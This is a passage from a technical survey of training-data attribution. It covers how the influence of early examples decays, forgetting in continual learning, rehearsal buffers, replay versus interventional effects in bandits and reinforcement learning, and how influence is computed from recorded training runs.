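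As with TracIn, this account of the damage differs from the effect of removing an update. In the Nur-Sultan example, the first denial lowers the log odds by 0.09 and the last by only 0.01, so the first gets nine times as much blame. The denials are identical, though, so training on 129 of them gives the same result whichever one is missing. Removing any one of them raises the final log odds by about 0.01. The blame for all 130 adds up to the whole fall of 4.4, whereas their separate removal effects add up to only 1.3. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is local in time. It can describe how a behaviour declined step by step, but predicting what would have happened without one of the updates also requires working out how the later updates would have changed.

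### How quickly new facts fade

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured forgetting one training step at a time. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted invented passages, such as a description of a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, repeated either word for word or as paraphrases. They tested the models with 1,800 incomplete sentences and recorded the log probability $\ell$ of the missing words, which jumped after each exposure and then declined.

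They describe the decline by the share of the gain that is left $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

This share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of $t$, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Constant curvature in a single direction would give exponential decay instead. A mixture of many directions, some steep and some nearly flat, could produce the slower curve, though the experiment doesn't test this.

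Exact repetition gave larger gains than paraphrasing, but the model lost those gains faster. In the middle of the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after verbatim repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases, and the total gains ended up similar. The ability to combine facts from several sentences grew least but also faded most slowly. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made each exposure more effective at first, but the model was projected to lose the gains completely after dozens of times fewer training tokens.

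Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if the interval between mentions of it in training stays below some threshold. If the interval is longer, the model loses what it gained from each mention before the next one arrives, so the gains don't accumulate enough for it to state the fact. This would explain why language models know little about obscure subjects, but it is an extrapolation, and the researchers expect the threshold to vary between types of fact.

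A share of zero would mean that the behaviour is gone, but the passage could still have a removal effect. The formula compares the model with its own state before it saw the passage, and later text may have changed the probability of the missing words for unrelated reasons. Isolating the removal effect requires a model that went through the same later training without the passage. The coin-flip experiment with OLMo 2 described earlier came closer to that comparison, because every document had a matched partner that the model did not train on.

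Models also forget during ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on questions about well-known and obscure entities, and found that the model kept learning some facts and forgetting others as training went on.

### What the later data contain

How long a model retains a fact seems to depend more on what it is trained on afterward than on how it learned the fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. Teaching the later facts with varied examples substantially raised accuracy on the earlier ones, while varying the examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. An attribution method that uses only an example and its immediate effect therefore can't predict how long the effect will last.

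*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that when a pretrained model learns something closely related to what it learned before, the new knowledge undermines the old. This fits the earlier point about overlapping gradients.

Training a model on statements that contradict what it has learned can also damage its memory of unrelated facts. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 more, and then on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set. The contradictions severely damaged the models' memory of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to them. None of the strategies it tried for choosing which neurons to update prevented this. The largest GPT-2 model forgot many of the unrelated facts even when it failed to learn the contradictory ones.

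Ren and colleagues' notion of a collision may explain the loss of unrelated facts. When a training example contradicts something the model firmly believes, the large prediction error causes a large change in the weights, which may disturb other facts that depend on the same weights. But the experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show that the documents behind the lost facts no longer affect the model.

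A model trained on contradictory information doesn't always switch to the new answer. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on false versions of facts, for example that the capital of Germany is Paris. For facts the model had not known beforehand, it gave the false answer 55.6% of the time after training, the correct answer 7.1% of the time, and neither 37.2% of the time.

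Pretraining may have left some knowledge in the weights that practice with the question format made accessible. Or the model may have already known some of these facts in part, since the researchers based the division on correct answers across all the test wordings. Either way, examples from pretraining may have influenced the final answer more than the model's earlier answers suggested.

### Which examples models forget first

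Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image classifiers tend to forget last what they learned first. They split a set of images with 100 classes into two tasks of 50 classes each and trained ten networks on one task and then on the other, with 100 passes over each. They defined an image's learning speed as the fraction of passes after which a network classified it correctly:

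$$\text{speed}(x,y)=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf 1\big[f^{e}(x)=y\big]$$

where $E$ is the number of passes and $f^e$ is the network after pass $e$. The share of networks that still recognised an image after the second task correlated almost perfectly with its average learning speed ($r=0.995$). They averaged over groups of images, so individual images vary more than this figure suggests.

"Learned first" here refers to images that were easy to learn, not images shown earlier, since the networks saw all of a task's training images on every pass. The correlation also comes from test images, which have no removal effect because the networks never trained on them. The networks forgot how to classify these images. The result helps predict which behaviours will disappear, but it doesn't rank training examples by their lasting influence.

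One ranking may even be roughly the reverse of the other. An easy image probably resembles many training images, so its classification is robust but doesn't depend on any single one of them. Hacohen and Tuytelaars' experiments with a rehearsal buffer, a store of old examples mixed into later training, are consistent with this. Larger buffers mainly helped the networks remember images they had learned more slowly. The best buffers left out both the easiest images, which the networks would remember anyway, and the hardest, which they would forget anyway.

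### Forgotten or only hidden?

A model can sometimes recover a lost behaviour with little or no further training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which a different prompt restored lost abilities, and notes that accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show whether knowledge was erased or hidden.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that in many cases of apparent forgetting, the model still has the knowledge. In their experiments on synthetic data, the first few steps on a new task could disrupt "task alignment", roughly the model's ability to apply its knowledge in the way the old task requires, though the knowledge itself often remained. Freezing the lowest layers during later training substantially reduced the problem in four continual-learning settings. The Qwen3-4B model that stopped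 answering with a single letter but still chose the right answer fits this description well.

Measuring how quickly a model relearns something is a more sensitive test than asking it again. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) traces the idea to classical research on memory, which defines savings as faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting. In the Nur-Sultan example, a model that once saw the 100 affirmations needs about 30 new ones to get from 0.10 back to 0.5, while a model that saw only the denials needs about 33. The savings are small, but they show that the early texts still affect how the model learns.

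Researchers have compared a model's relearning with its own first attempt, with learning a different association, and with learning by a model that never saw the material. The first attempt is a poor baseline if the model has since become a better learner.

*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained a network on ten visual tasks in succession, practising the old ones again whenever a new one arrived. The effort needed to relearn an old task to the required level fell roughly as a power law with the number of times the network had trained on it, and by the last few episodes the network hardly forgot the first task. But from the third task onwards, earlier learning also made new tasks easier to learn. Old tasks may therefore have become easier to relearn partly because the network had improved generally rather than because it remembered them. To measure the removal effect,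 one would compare the network's relearning with that of a model given the same training without the old examples.

### Early examples that change how later ones work

An example can also influence a model indirectly, by changing how much the model learns from later data. Suppose a model's prediction is the product $ab$, where $b$ is the strength of a feature in its lower layers and $a$ is how heavily its output relies on that feature. Early examples from another task raise $b$ from 0.1 to 1. The model then trains for 20 steps towards a prediction of 1, starting from $a=0$ and adjusting only $a$, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-0.1b^2$, so the prediction reaches 0.88. Without the early examples, it would reach only 0.02.

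The early examples gave no information about the target, and before the 20 later steps they had no effect on this prediction. If the model later forgot the early task completely but kept the feature, those examples would still be responsible for most of the result.

The first-order formula from the earlier discussion of decay can represent this kind of influence, because the exact Hessian contains a term that links the two weights. For half the squared error, that term is

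$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,\tfrac12(ab-1)^2=2ab-1$$

which equals −1 when $a=0$. A small increase in $b$ therefore makes the next step on $a$ larger. The gradient-product approximation that Wang and colleagues use gives $(ab-1)^2ab$ for the same term, which is zero when $a=0$. So at the start of learning, when the feature matters most, their method would miss the indirect influence entirely.

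Real networks show effects of this kind. *Retentive or Forgetful?* found that randomly initialised language models stored new facts only temporarily, while pretrained models retained them much better. The pretraining texts therefore affected how long the models kept unrelated facts they learned later. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) proposes that forgetting also depends on how a network's internal features are organised. Networks with cleanly separated features forgot substantially less than networks with entangled ones, provided that the new training data varied in ways that matched the separated features.

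The influence can be harmful as well. Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of medical papers and then tested how quickly checkpoints from different times could learn other tasks. Later checkpoints learned mathematics, programming and question answering more slowly, though not new medical text. Part of the reason is that the readout matrix $W$ had adapted to medical text. They measured how much of the prediction error on a task $\mathcal D$ passes through it to the layers below:

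$$R_{\mathcal D}=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac{\|W^{\top}g_u\|^2}{\|g_u\|^2}\right]$$

$R_{\mathcal D}$ fell for the other tasks during the medical training. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost learning speed, and it helped most where $R_{\mathcal D}$ had fallen furthest (rank correlation 0.83). In such a model, a maths example may have so little influence because of the medical papers that came before it.

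*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) proposes another mechanism. As pretraining goes on, a model draws on fewer of its internal memory vectors, so new knowledge may keep overwriting the same ones. If so, earlier training makes later facts more likely to displace each other.

Indirect influence makes it harder to divide credit among examples. In the example with $a$ and $b$, removing the early examples lowers the prediction by 0.86, and removing the 20 later steps lowers it by 0.88. The two effects add up to almost twice the prediction because neither group of examples has much effect without the other.

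### Many examples behind one belief

Redundant examples have the opposite problem, since their separate effects add up to less than their combined effect. After the 100 affirmations in the Nur-Sultan example, the model gives the claim a probability of about 0.90. Removing any one of them lowers the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, but removing all of them returns it to 0.5.

The gap between the documents' separate effects and their joint effect grows with more evidence. The separate effects of the 100 affirmations on the log odds add up to about 1.0, but their joint effect is 2.2. With 1,000 affirmations, the separate effects still add up to about 1.0, but the joint effect is 4.6. A model's firmest beliefs are therefore the hardest to trace to single documents, and even perfect estimates of leave-one-out effects would be near zero for every document.

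Removing every text that states the fact avoids this problem, but requires deciding in advance which texts belong to the group. A search for the name "Nur-Sultan" would miss texts that support the claim using different words, and those remaining texts could sustain the belief. The group would also exclude examples whose influence is indirect.

How much an example matters also depends on the other data. The 100 affirmations together raised the log odds by 2.2 before the model was trained on the denials, but by only about 0.3 afterward. If a developer later decided that the denials were unreliable and retrained without them, the affirmations would regain their full effect. So an early group of documents can have little influence on the current model and still determine what the model would believe if the developer removed other documents.

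## What changes when the data stream drifts or depends on the model?

At Bosch, the meaning of a normal sensor reading changes whenever a new product enters production, regardless of the maintenance model. When a stream drifts for outside reasons like this, one can still ask what would have happened without an example, but the answer depends on when one asks. At Cursor, the next batch of data depends partly on the model, because users can only accept or reject the suggestions it shows them. The question then has two meanings, and the two answers can have opposite signs.

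### Influence at a given time

On a steadily drifting stream, a model never settles at a minimum, because the minimum keeps moving. Suppose the target starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 at every step, and each step moves a single weight a tenth of the way to the current target. The weight ends up trailing the target by 0.1, because at that gap each step covers the distance the target has just moved. The gradient on each new example stays at about 0.1 in size while the drift lasts. Pooling the data doesn't help, because after 1,000 steps the targets average about 5 while the weight is near 10. An influence function for the pool would therefore describe a model with a weight of about 5 instead of the model that was trained.

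The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect still applies, but it has to refer to a specific version of the model. For the version at a given date, the effect is the difference in loss between the runs with and without the example at that date, instead of at the end of training.

Suppose each step moves the weight halfway to the current example's target, and the stream has two examples from an old machine (target 1), then two from a new machine (target 0). The weight starts at 0 and moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and then 0.1875. The table shows how the first example affects the loss for each machine. A positive number means the example helped.

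| Query | After two steps | After four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | +0.094 | +0.053 |
| New machine | −0.156 | −0.010 |

Between the two dates, the example's effect on the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Its harm to predictions about the new machine falls by 94%, but its benefit for the old machine falls by less than half, because the model's error on the old machine has grown and the same small change in the weight changes the loss more when the error is large. A company that releases a new version every week would therefore get a different ranking of its early data each week and for each machine.

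### Old examples that return

An example in a rehearsal buffer occurs in training once when it first arrives and again each time the training program draws it from the buffer. The latest occurrence may be only a few steps old, so an example from the first task can influence the model as much as one from the current task.

The effect of removing such an example depends on what would have taken its place in the buffer. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the example's target. The model trains on two old-task examples, with targets 1 and 0.8, then on a new example with target 0, rehearses the target-1 example, and trains on another 0. The weight ends at 0.331. If the target-1 example had never existed and its place in the buffer had stayed empty, the weight would have ended at 0.100, a change of about −0.23. If the buffer had stored the target-0.8 example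 instead, the weight would have ended at 0.250, a change of about −0.08. As with a gap in a batch, leaving the place empty suits questions about the recorded run, while filling it suits predictions about a new run.

Researchers first used influence in this setting to decide what a buffer should keep. In *Exploring Example Influence in Continual Learning*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguish an example's influence on old tasks, which they call stability, from its influence on the new task, which they call plasticity. They define both by deleting the example and retraining. Because that takes too much computation, their method, MetaSP, makes one trial update and measures how the loss on two small validation sets would respond to a change in each example's weight. One set comes from the buffer and represents the old tasks, and the other comes from the new task's training data. If the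 trial update is a single gradient step, the result is close to TracIn's product of gradients at that step.

Every example gets both scores, whichever task it belongs to, and the scores often conflict. MetaSP combines them by finding the mixture with the smallest length:

$$I^*=\gamma I_{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)I_{\text{new}},\qquad \gamma=\arg\min_{0\le\gamma\le1}\|\gamma I_{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)I_{\text{new}}\|^2$$

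Suppose a batch has two examples, and giving them more weight changes the old-task loss at rates of −3 and 1 and the new-task loss at rates of 1 and −1. Then $\gamma=0.3$ and the combined scores are $I^*=(-0.2,-0.4)$. MetaSP subtracts these scores from the examples' weights in the loss, which raises the weights by 0.2 and 0.4. To first order, the old-task loss changes by −3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = −0.2, and the new-task loss also changes by −0.2. Both losses fall, although raising the weight of either example alone would have increased one of them. MetaSP also uses the combined scores to choose which examples to store and which to drop.

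Sun and colleagues reported less forgetting and steadier learning of new tasks on standard image benchmarks. But the score accounts for only the next update, whereas a stored example may stay in the buffer for many tasks. The score also measures stability on a sample from the buffer, so it is a poor measure of stability on the old tasks if the buffer represents them badly.

### How one selection biases the next

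A different group, Sun, Mu and Hua (2023), in *Regularizing Second-Order Influences for Continual Learning*, worked out what happens when a buffer chosen by influence supplies the data for the next choice. At each round, their baseline method pools the current buffer with the new data, estimates each example's influence on the loss over the pool, and drops the least useful examples until the rest fit. Now give an example $z$ slightly more weight in one round. In the next round, this changes the influence score of a candidate $z'$ at the rate

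$$I^{(2)}(z,z')=-\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$$

This is called a second-order influence, since it is an influence on an influence score. (If the model also trains on $z$ in the next round, $z$ changes the Hessian, which adds another term.) More useful candidates have lower scores, so the formula favours candidates whose gradients resemble that of $z$.

Suppose the Hessian is the identity, the pool's gradients sum to (1, 1), and two candidates have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both score −1, so they tie. If the previous round had given an extra weight of 0.2 to an example with gradient (1, 0), the scores would be −1.2 and −1, and the first candidate would be selected because it resembles the earlier example. Selecting it shifts the next round's scores in the same direction. The buffer becomes less varied, and a chance imbalance from an early round grows most because it affects the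 most later selections.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to penalise selections that would disturb later influence scores. The exact disturbance depends on future data, so they minimise an upper bound on it. Under different simplifications, the penalty reduces to one of two older rules, either keeping the buffer's total gradient close to that of all the data or keeping the examples diverse. Their method beat the leading methods of the time on three image benchmarks, which is evidence that it selects better buffers but doesn't show that its influence scores are accurate. Hacohen and Tuytelaars later chose examples by how quickly the model learns them, which needs no Hessian.

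Choosing a buffer by influence also makes the training data depend on the model, even if the incoming stream does not. Removing one early example would slightly change the weights and therefore the influence scores, so the buffer might keep different examples.

### Two ways to remove an interaction

Rege analyses the general case, in which the learner's current state affects what data arrive next. His model has a fixed number of rounds, and in each one the learner sees an interaction, such as an action and its reward, and then updates. Removing an occurrence means setting the weight of that update to zero, so the interaction still takes place but the learner doesn't learn from it.

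There are two ways to define what happens afterwards. The replay effect trains the changed learner on the later data as recorded. The interventional effect keeps everything up to and including the occurrence, then lets the changed learner collect new data from then on. In the earlier example of Cursor's missing Monday-morning batch, only the interventional effect accounts for the change in that afternoon's data.

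Write $h$ for the recorded history up to the occurrence, $c$ for a possible continuation, and $F$ for the measure of interest, applied to the final weights. Let $\theta(h,c)$ be the final weights with the update and $\theta'(h,c)$ those without it, and let $Q$ and $Q'$ be the probabilities of each continuation for the original and the changed learner. Then

$$\Delta^{\text{rep}}(c)=F(\theta'(h,c))-F(\theta(h,c))$$

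$$\Delta^{\text{int}}=\sum_c Q'(c\mid h)\,F(\theta'(h,c))-\sum_c Q(c\mid h)\,F(\theta(h,c))$$

The replay effect describes one continuation, while the interventional effect averages over all of them. The interventional effect fixes the history exactly up to the occurrence, because fixing what came later would turn it into the replay effect, and fixing less would make it unclear which interaction the effect belongs to.

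When the later data don't depend on the learner, $Q'=Q$, and the interventional effect is the average replay effect. This applies to Bosch's sensor stream as long as the model's maintenance predictions don't change how the machines run. If engineers service a machine because the model predicted a fault, the later readings depend on the model.

### A bandit where the two effects disagree

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. Rege uses one with two arms and two rounds. The learner's state is the probability $p$ of choosing arm 1, and a reward changes its log odds:

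$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\begin{cases}+\eta/p & \text{if arm 1 paid}\\ -\eta/(1-p) & \text{if arm 0 paid}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm compensates for how rarely the learner tries it. If there is no reward, nothing changes.

In Rege's proof, $p$ starts at 1/4. In the first round, the learner chooses arm 1 and receives a reward, and the learning rate is $(\ln 3)/4$. The update raises the log odds from $-\ln 3$ to 0, so the learner enters the second round with $p=1/2$ rather than the $p=1/4$ it would have without the update. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one almost as often. The proof requires a learning rate above 1 in the second round but doesn't fix the remaining values. This example uses a rate of 1.5 and has arm 0 give a reward 90% of the time. The second round then has three possible outcomes.

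| Second round | Probability with the update | Probability without it | Final $p$ with the update | Final $p$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the update, the average final $p$ is 0.523. The average replay effect is calculated by keeping the original probabilities and using the final values without the update. This gives an average of 0.528, so the first reward appears to have made the learner slightly less likely to choose the better arm. The interventional effect also uses the changed probabilities. The average then drops to 0.296, so the first reward in fact made the learner much more likely to choose the better arm.

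The replay result comes from the division by $p$. When a learner gives arm 1 a probability of only 1/4, a reward from that arm raises the learner's log odds by 6 instead of 3, which puts them above those of the learner that had already learned. But the learner at 1/4 is also half as likely to try arm 1, and replay doesn't account for that.

Rege's decomposition separates the two parts. It concerns a small change in the update's weight instead of complete removal, and the resulting rates of change are influences, written $\mathcal I$. With $\dot Q$ for the rate at which each continuation's probability changes,

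$$\mathcal I^{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal I^{\text{rep}}\big]+\sum_c\dot Q(c\mid h)\,F(\theta(h,c))$$

For the bandit, this gives 0.226 = −0.010 + 0.236. The second term, the sum over continuations, is large because giving the first update more weight raises the chance of choosing arm 1 at a rate of 0.275, and the final $p$ is on average 0.860 higher after arm 1 than after arm 0. This sum would be zero if the learner's state didn't affect which arm it tried, or if every continuation led to the same final value.

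Rege also explains the reversal informally, with a learner that gets no reward from a poor arm and corrects itself. This explanation doesn't fit his bandit, where a round without a reward changes nothing. His proof uses a rewarded choice of the better arm, as here.

The example is also extreme. A single reward in the second round moves $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.95 or 0.05. And since the arms pay almost equally well, the large change in $p$ costs the learner only about 0.023 in expected reward. For small learning rates, Rege proves that the two influences nearly agree. If $p$ stays between $b$ and $1-b$ in a bandit with $n$ later rounds and a constant learning rate $\eta\le b/(1-b)$, the gap between the interventional and the average replay influence on the final $p$ is at most

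$$\frac{n^2\eta^2}{16\,b^3}$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $b=0.25$, the limit on the gap is 0.0004 for one later round. The replay influence can be at most 0.01, so replay is a good approximation. After five later rounds, the limit on the gap has also reached 0.01. A small learning rate therefore guarantees agreement only over short stretches, although the true gap may stay much smaller than the limit.

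### What recorded data cannot show

Rege proves that replays don't determine the interventional effect in general, no matter how many are collected. The most they could provide is the probability of every continuation under the original learner and the final result of running the changed learner on each one, and even this isn't enough.

His counterexample has two rounds. After the first, the learner's state $\theta$ is 0 if it made the update and −1 if it did not. In the second, the environment returns 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The final measure is the returned value. In the original run, the learner made the update, so $\theta=0$ and the probability is 1/2 for every $\gamma$. Replaying a recorded 1 gives 1 and replaying a recorded 0 gives 0, so neither the records nor the replays can be used to distinguish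 environments with different $\gamma$. Yet without the update, the chance of a 1 falls to 0.018 if $\gamma=4$ and rises to 0.982 if $\gamma=-4$.

Replay lacks information about how the environment would react to a learner it never interacted with. If Cursor's users had only ever used one version of Tab, recomputing on their recorded reactions could not reveal how they would react to a version that behaved differently. The theorem implies that nobody can tell from replays alone whether replay has gone wrong, but it doesn't imply that replay usually does.

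### When the action probabilities are enough

The interventional effect can be identified if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions. The situations it faces and the rewards it gets may depend on everything in the record so far, including its own past actions, but not on its weights in any other way. The probability of a continuation is then a product of terms for situations, actions and rewards, and only the action terms differ between the original and the changed learner. Everything else cancels in the ratio:

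$$\frac{Q'(c\mid h)}{Q(c\mid h)}=\prod_{s>t}\frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}=\Lambda(c),\qquad \sum_cQ'(c\mid h)F(\theta'(h,c))=\mathbb E\big[\Lambda(c)\,F(\theta'(h,c))\big]$$

Here $t$ is the round of the removed occurrence, $x_s$ is the situation in a later round $s$, $a_s$ is the action taken in that round, and $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's probability of choosing it. The expectation is over data from the original learner. One also has to know the update rule, be able to calculate $F$, and have overlap, which means that the original learner gives nonzero probability to every action the changed learner might take.

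In the bandit, the changed learner is half as likely to choose arm 1 and 1.5 times as likely to choose arm 0. Weighting the three outcomes by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 gives 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.993 + 1.5 × 0.45 × 0.043 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 0.250, which is again 0.296. The calculation uses no data from the changed learner.

Identification concerns the whole distribution of histories, but a deployed product has only one, which supplies a single term of the expectation. The importance weights can also vary widely. If the changed learner chose between two actions with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 where the original used 0.5 and 0.5, the average squared weight would grow by 1% per round. After 1,000 rounds it would be about 21,000, so a usable estimate would need tens of thousands of histories. This problem is smaller when an update is slightly reweighted than when it is removed.

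If situations or rewards depend on the weights in some unknown way, identification fails again, by the same argument as in the counterexample.

### Which systems meet the condition

Reinforcement learning in a simulator usually meets the condition. A simulated robot's next position depends on its current position and its action, not on the weights that produced the action, and most training methods sample actions from a known distribution. But anyone with the simulator can rerun training without the occurrence and measure the interventional effect directly.

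The condition also holds when a language model trains on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed automatic grader. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-Neo, an open 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce less toxic text using prompts from a public dataset and rewards from a separate classifier. They sampled from the model's full distribution over tokens, so every continuation had some probability. If they had always taken the most likely token or excluded unlikely ones, a small change in the weights could have led to text the original model would never have produced, and overlap would fail. If a training program picks harder problems as the model improves, the prompts also depend on the weights, though it may be possible to recompute the choice from a recorded rule.

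Deployed products are harder to classify. A programmer's next edit depends on which suggestions Tab has shown. This is allowed as long as the log contains every suggestion and its probability. Engineers are also allowed to change the rewards after reading the log, as Cursor's might have done when Composer began issuing invalid commands. But if they test each new checkpoint privately and adjust the rewards in response, the rewards depend on the weights in a way that the log doesn't record. Users create similar unrecorded dependencies when they talk to each other or try the model elsewhere. Cursor's posts don't make clear whether its logs record all such dependencies.

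Rege's theorems all concern a finite number of rounds, each with finitely many possible interactions. For a product with no planned end, one has to choose a date for measuring the effect, as with a drifting stream.

### Letting the data change for a while

A compromise is to let the later data respond to the removed update for a limited time. In Rege's truncated version, the changed learner collects its own data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, it keeps updating until the end, but on data that follow the original learner's probabilities. Setting $L=0$ gives the average replay influence, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives the full interventional influence. The bandit has one later round, so the only choices are $L=0$, which gives −0.010, and $L=1$, which gives 0.226.

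The error equals the sum of the contributions from the omitted rounds. Each contribution is at most the product of three quantities: how much of the original change in the weights is left by that round, how strongly the data respond to a change in the weights, and how much the final result varies between the possible data. Suppose the removed update changes the weights by 0.1, the other two quantities multiply to 0.5 in every round, and each round multiplies the remaining change by at most $\rho$. The error is then at most

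$$0.1\times0.5\times\sum_{j\ge L}\rho^{\,j}=\frac{0.05\,\rho^{L}}{1-\rho}$$

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a window of 38 rounds if $\rho=0.9$ and 619 if $\rho=0.99$. If $\rho=1$, the formula puts no limit on the error in a long run. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because $\rho$ has to cover the direction in which the change fades most slowly. Belrose and Scherlis found thousands of directions that training left almost untouched, so this simplified limit can't justify a short window for a network like theirs. A short window might still be accurate if the changes that persist have little effect on what the model does.

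### Attribution within a single round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided the problem by limiting their question to a single round of training. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, the current policy collects a buffer of interactions, and the algorithm then takes several gradient steps on that buffer, with a limit on how far the policy may move. No new data arrive during the gradient steps, so removing a record can't change the later data in that round. The replay and interventional effects on the policy at the end of the round are therefore the same.

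Each record in the buffer contains a state, an action, a reward and an advantage estimate, which is the algorithm's guess at how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Hu and colleagues score records with TracIn, applied to the steps of that one round. They use two targets:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

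The action target shows which records made the policy more likely to take a particular action. The return target is a proxy for total reward. It is high when the policy favours actions with a positive advantage estimate $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$, judged on data generated by the policy at the start of the round. The same buffer can therefore be used for both training and evaluation.

The most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid, the researchers approximated the true advantage by playing the game on from each state many times. Many of the most harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, positive for a bad move or negative for a good one, and the errors were large.

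They also tracked how a simulated driver learned the habit of slowing down behind another car. Early in training, the most helpful records were those in which slowing down had a positive estimate or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, the most helpful records came mostly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end, almost all scores were close to zero and mostly noise. A record's influence therefore depended on how far the habit had developed, much as in the stagewise learning that Lee, Smith and colleagues described.

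The researchers used these scores to build a filter, IIF, that drops harmful records before each update. They reported faster learning and higher rewards on games, simulated robots and a language model. Liu and colleagues later tested IIF on six standard tasks, where it needed 53% to 86% as much data as unfiltered PPO to reach the same performance. But computing the scores takes time, and on two of the tasks IIF took longer overall.

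Rege describes such methods as proxies for his truncated version with a small window. The match is loose, because his version limits only how long the data may respond and still measures the effect on the final model. Hu and colleagues stop at the end of the round, so their scores also omit how later training changes the record's influence. They chose this limit because sampling is random and can't be differentiated directly, and they warned that errors from ignoring it could compound over rounds.

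### How much the changed data matter in practice

Liu and colleagues tracked influence across several rounds and found that single-round scores can be misleading. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that stabilised the lander looked harmful over one round but improved the policy over several. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

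They then tested how much it matters that removing records changes the data collected later. They removed random subsets of 4,096 records from the training of two simulated robots, retrained with newly collected data 32 times per subset, and compared the results with predictions. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores.

| Prediction | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
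| Follows later updates, ignores changes in the data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Follows both | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for later updates made a large difference, but accounting for the changed data made practically none. However, the experiment covered only two consecutive rounds, so the data could respond only once. The scores are also all low, so there may be an effect that neither prediction captures.

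The result on FrozenLake was different. The researchers removed single records, again with newly collected data. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 with the changed data included and 0.46 without it. The standard error of the lower figure is 0.16, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The learning rate was 50 times higher than for the robots, and the loss was much less sharply curved. The higher learning rate fits Rege's result that the two effects are close when steps are small.

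For some purposes, such as choosing which records to drop before retraining on the same data, the replay effect is still the right one to predict. Liu and colleagues' filter, RINSE, does this. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records by their influence at the end, then returns to the start and retrains on the recorded data without the most harmful records, collecting nothing new. On the same six tasks, RINSE needed between 45% and 75% as much data as unfiltered PPO. But a developer who wants to know how Composer would behave today if it had never received one batch of user reactions needs the interventional effect, and nobody has yet run a test of that on a deployed system of this kind.

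## How can early influence be estimated when the training history was recorded?

A developer who recorded the training run can estimate what would have changed without an early occurrence of an example, assuming the later data stay the same. None of the methods below estimates the interventional effect, in which removing the occurrence also changes the later data. The first-order formula behind these estimates combines the example's gradient when the model trained on it, the step Jacobians of all later updates, and the query gradient at the end of training. The methods differ in how much of this they read from storage. Exact unrolling uses the weights at every step, data value embedding uses a compressed gradient for each occurrence, and SOURCE uses a few checkpoints.

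### Working backwards through every step

It is easiest to evaluate the formula from the end of training. Let $u_k$ be the vector that measures how strongly the query's final loss responds to a small change in the weights at step $k$. Then

$$u_T=\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_T),\qquad u_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,u_{k+1},\qquad \mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z,q)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,u_{s+1}^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)$$

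The calculation requires only Hessian-vector products, not the full Hessian, and each product takes a few times as much computation as a gradient. For one query, a single backward pass scores every occurrence in the run.

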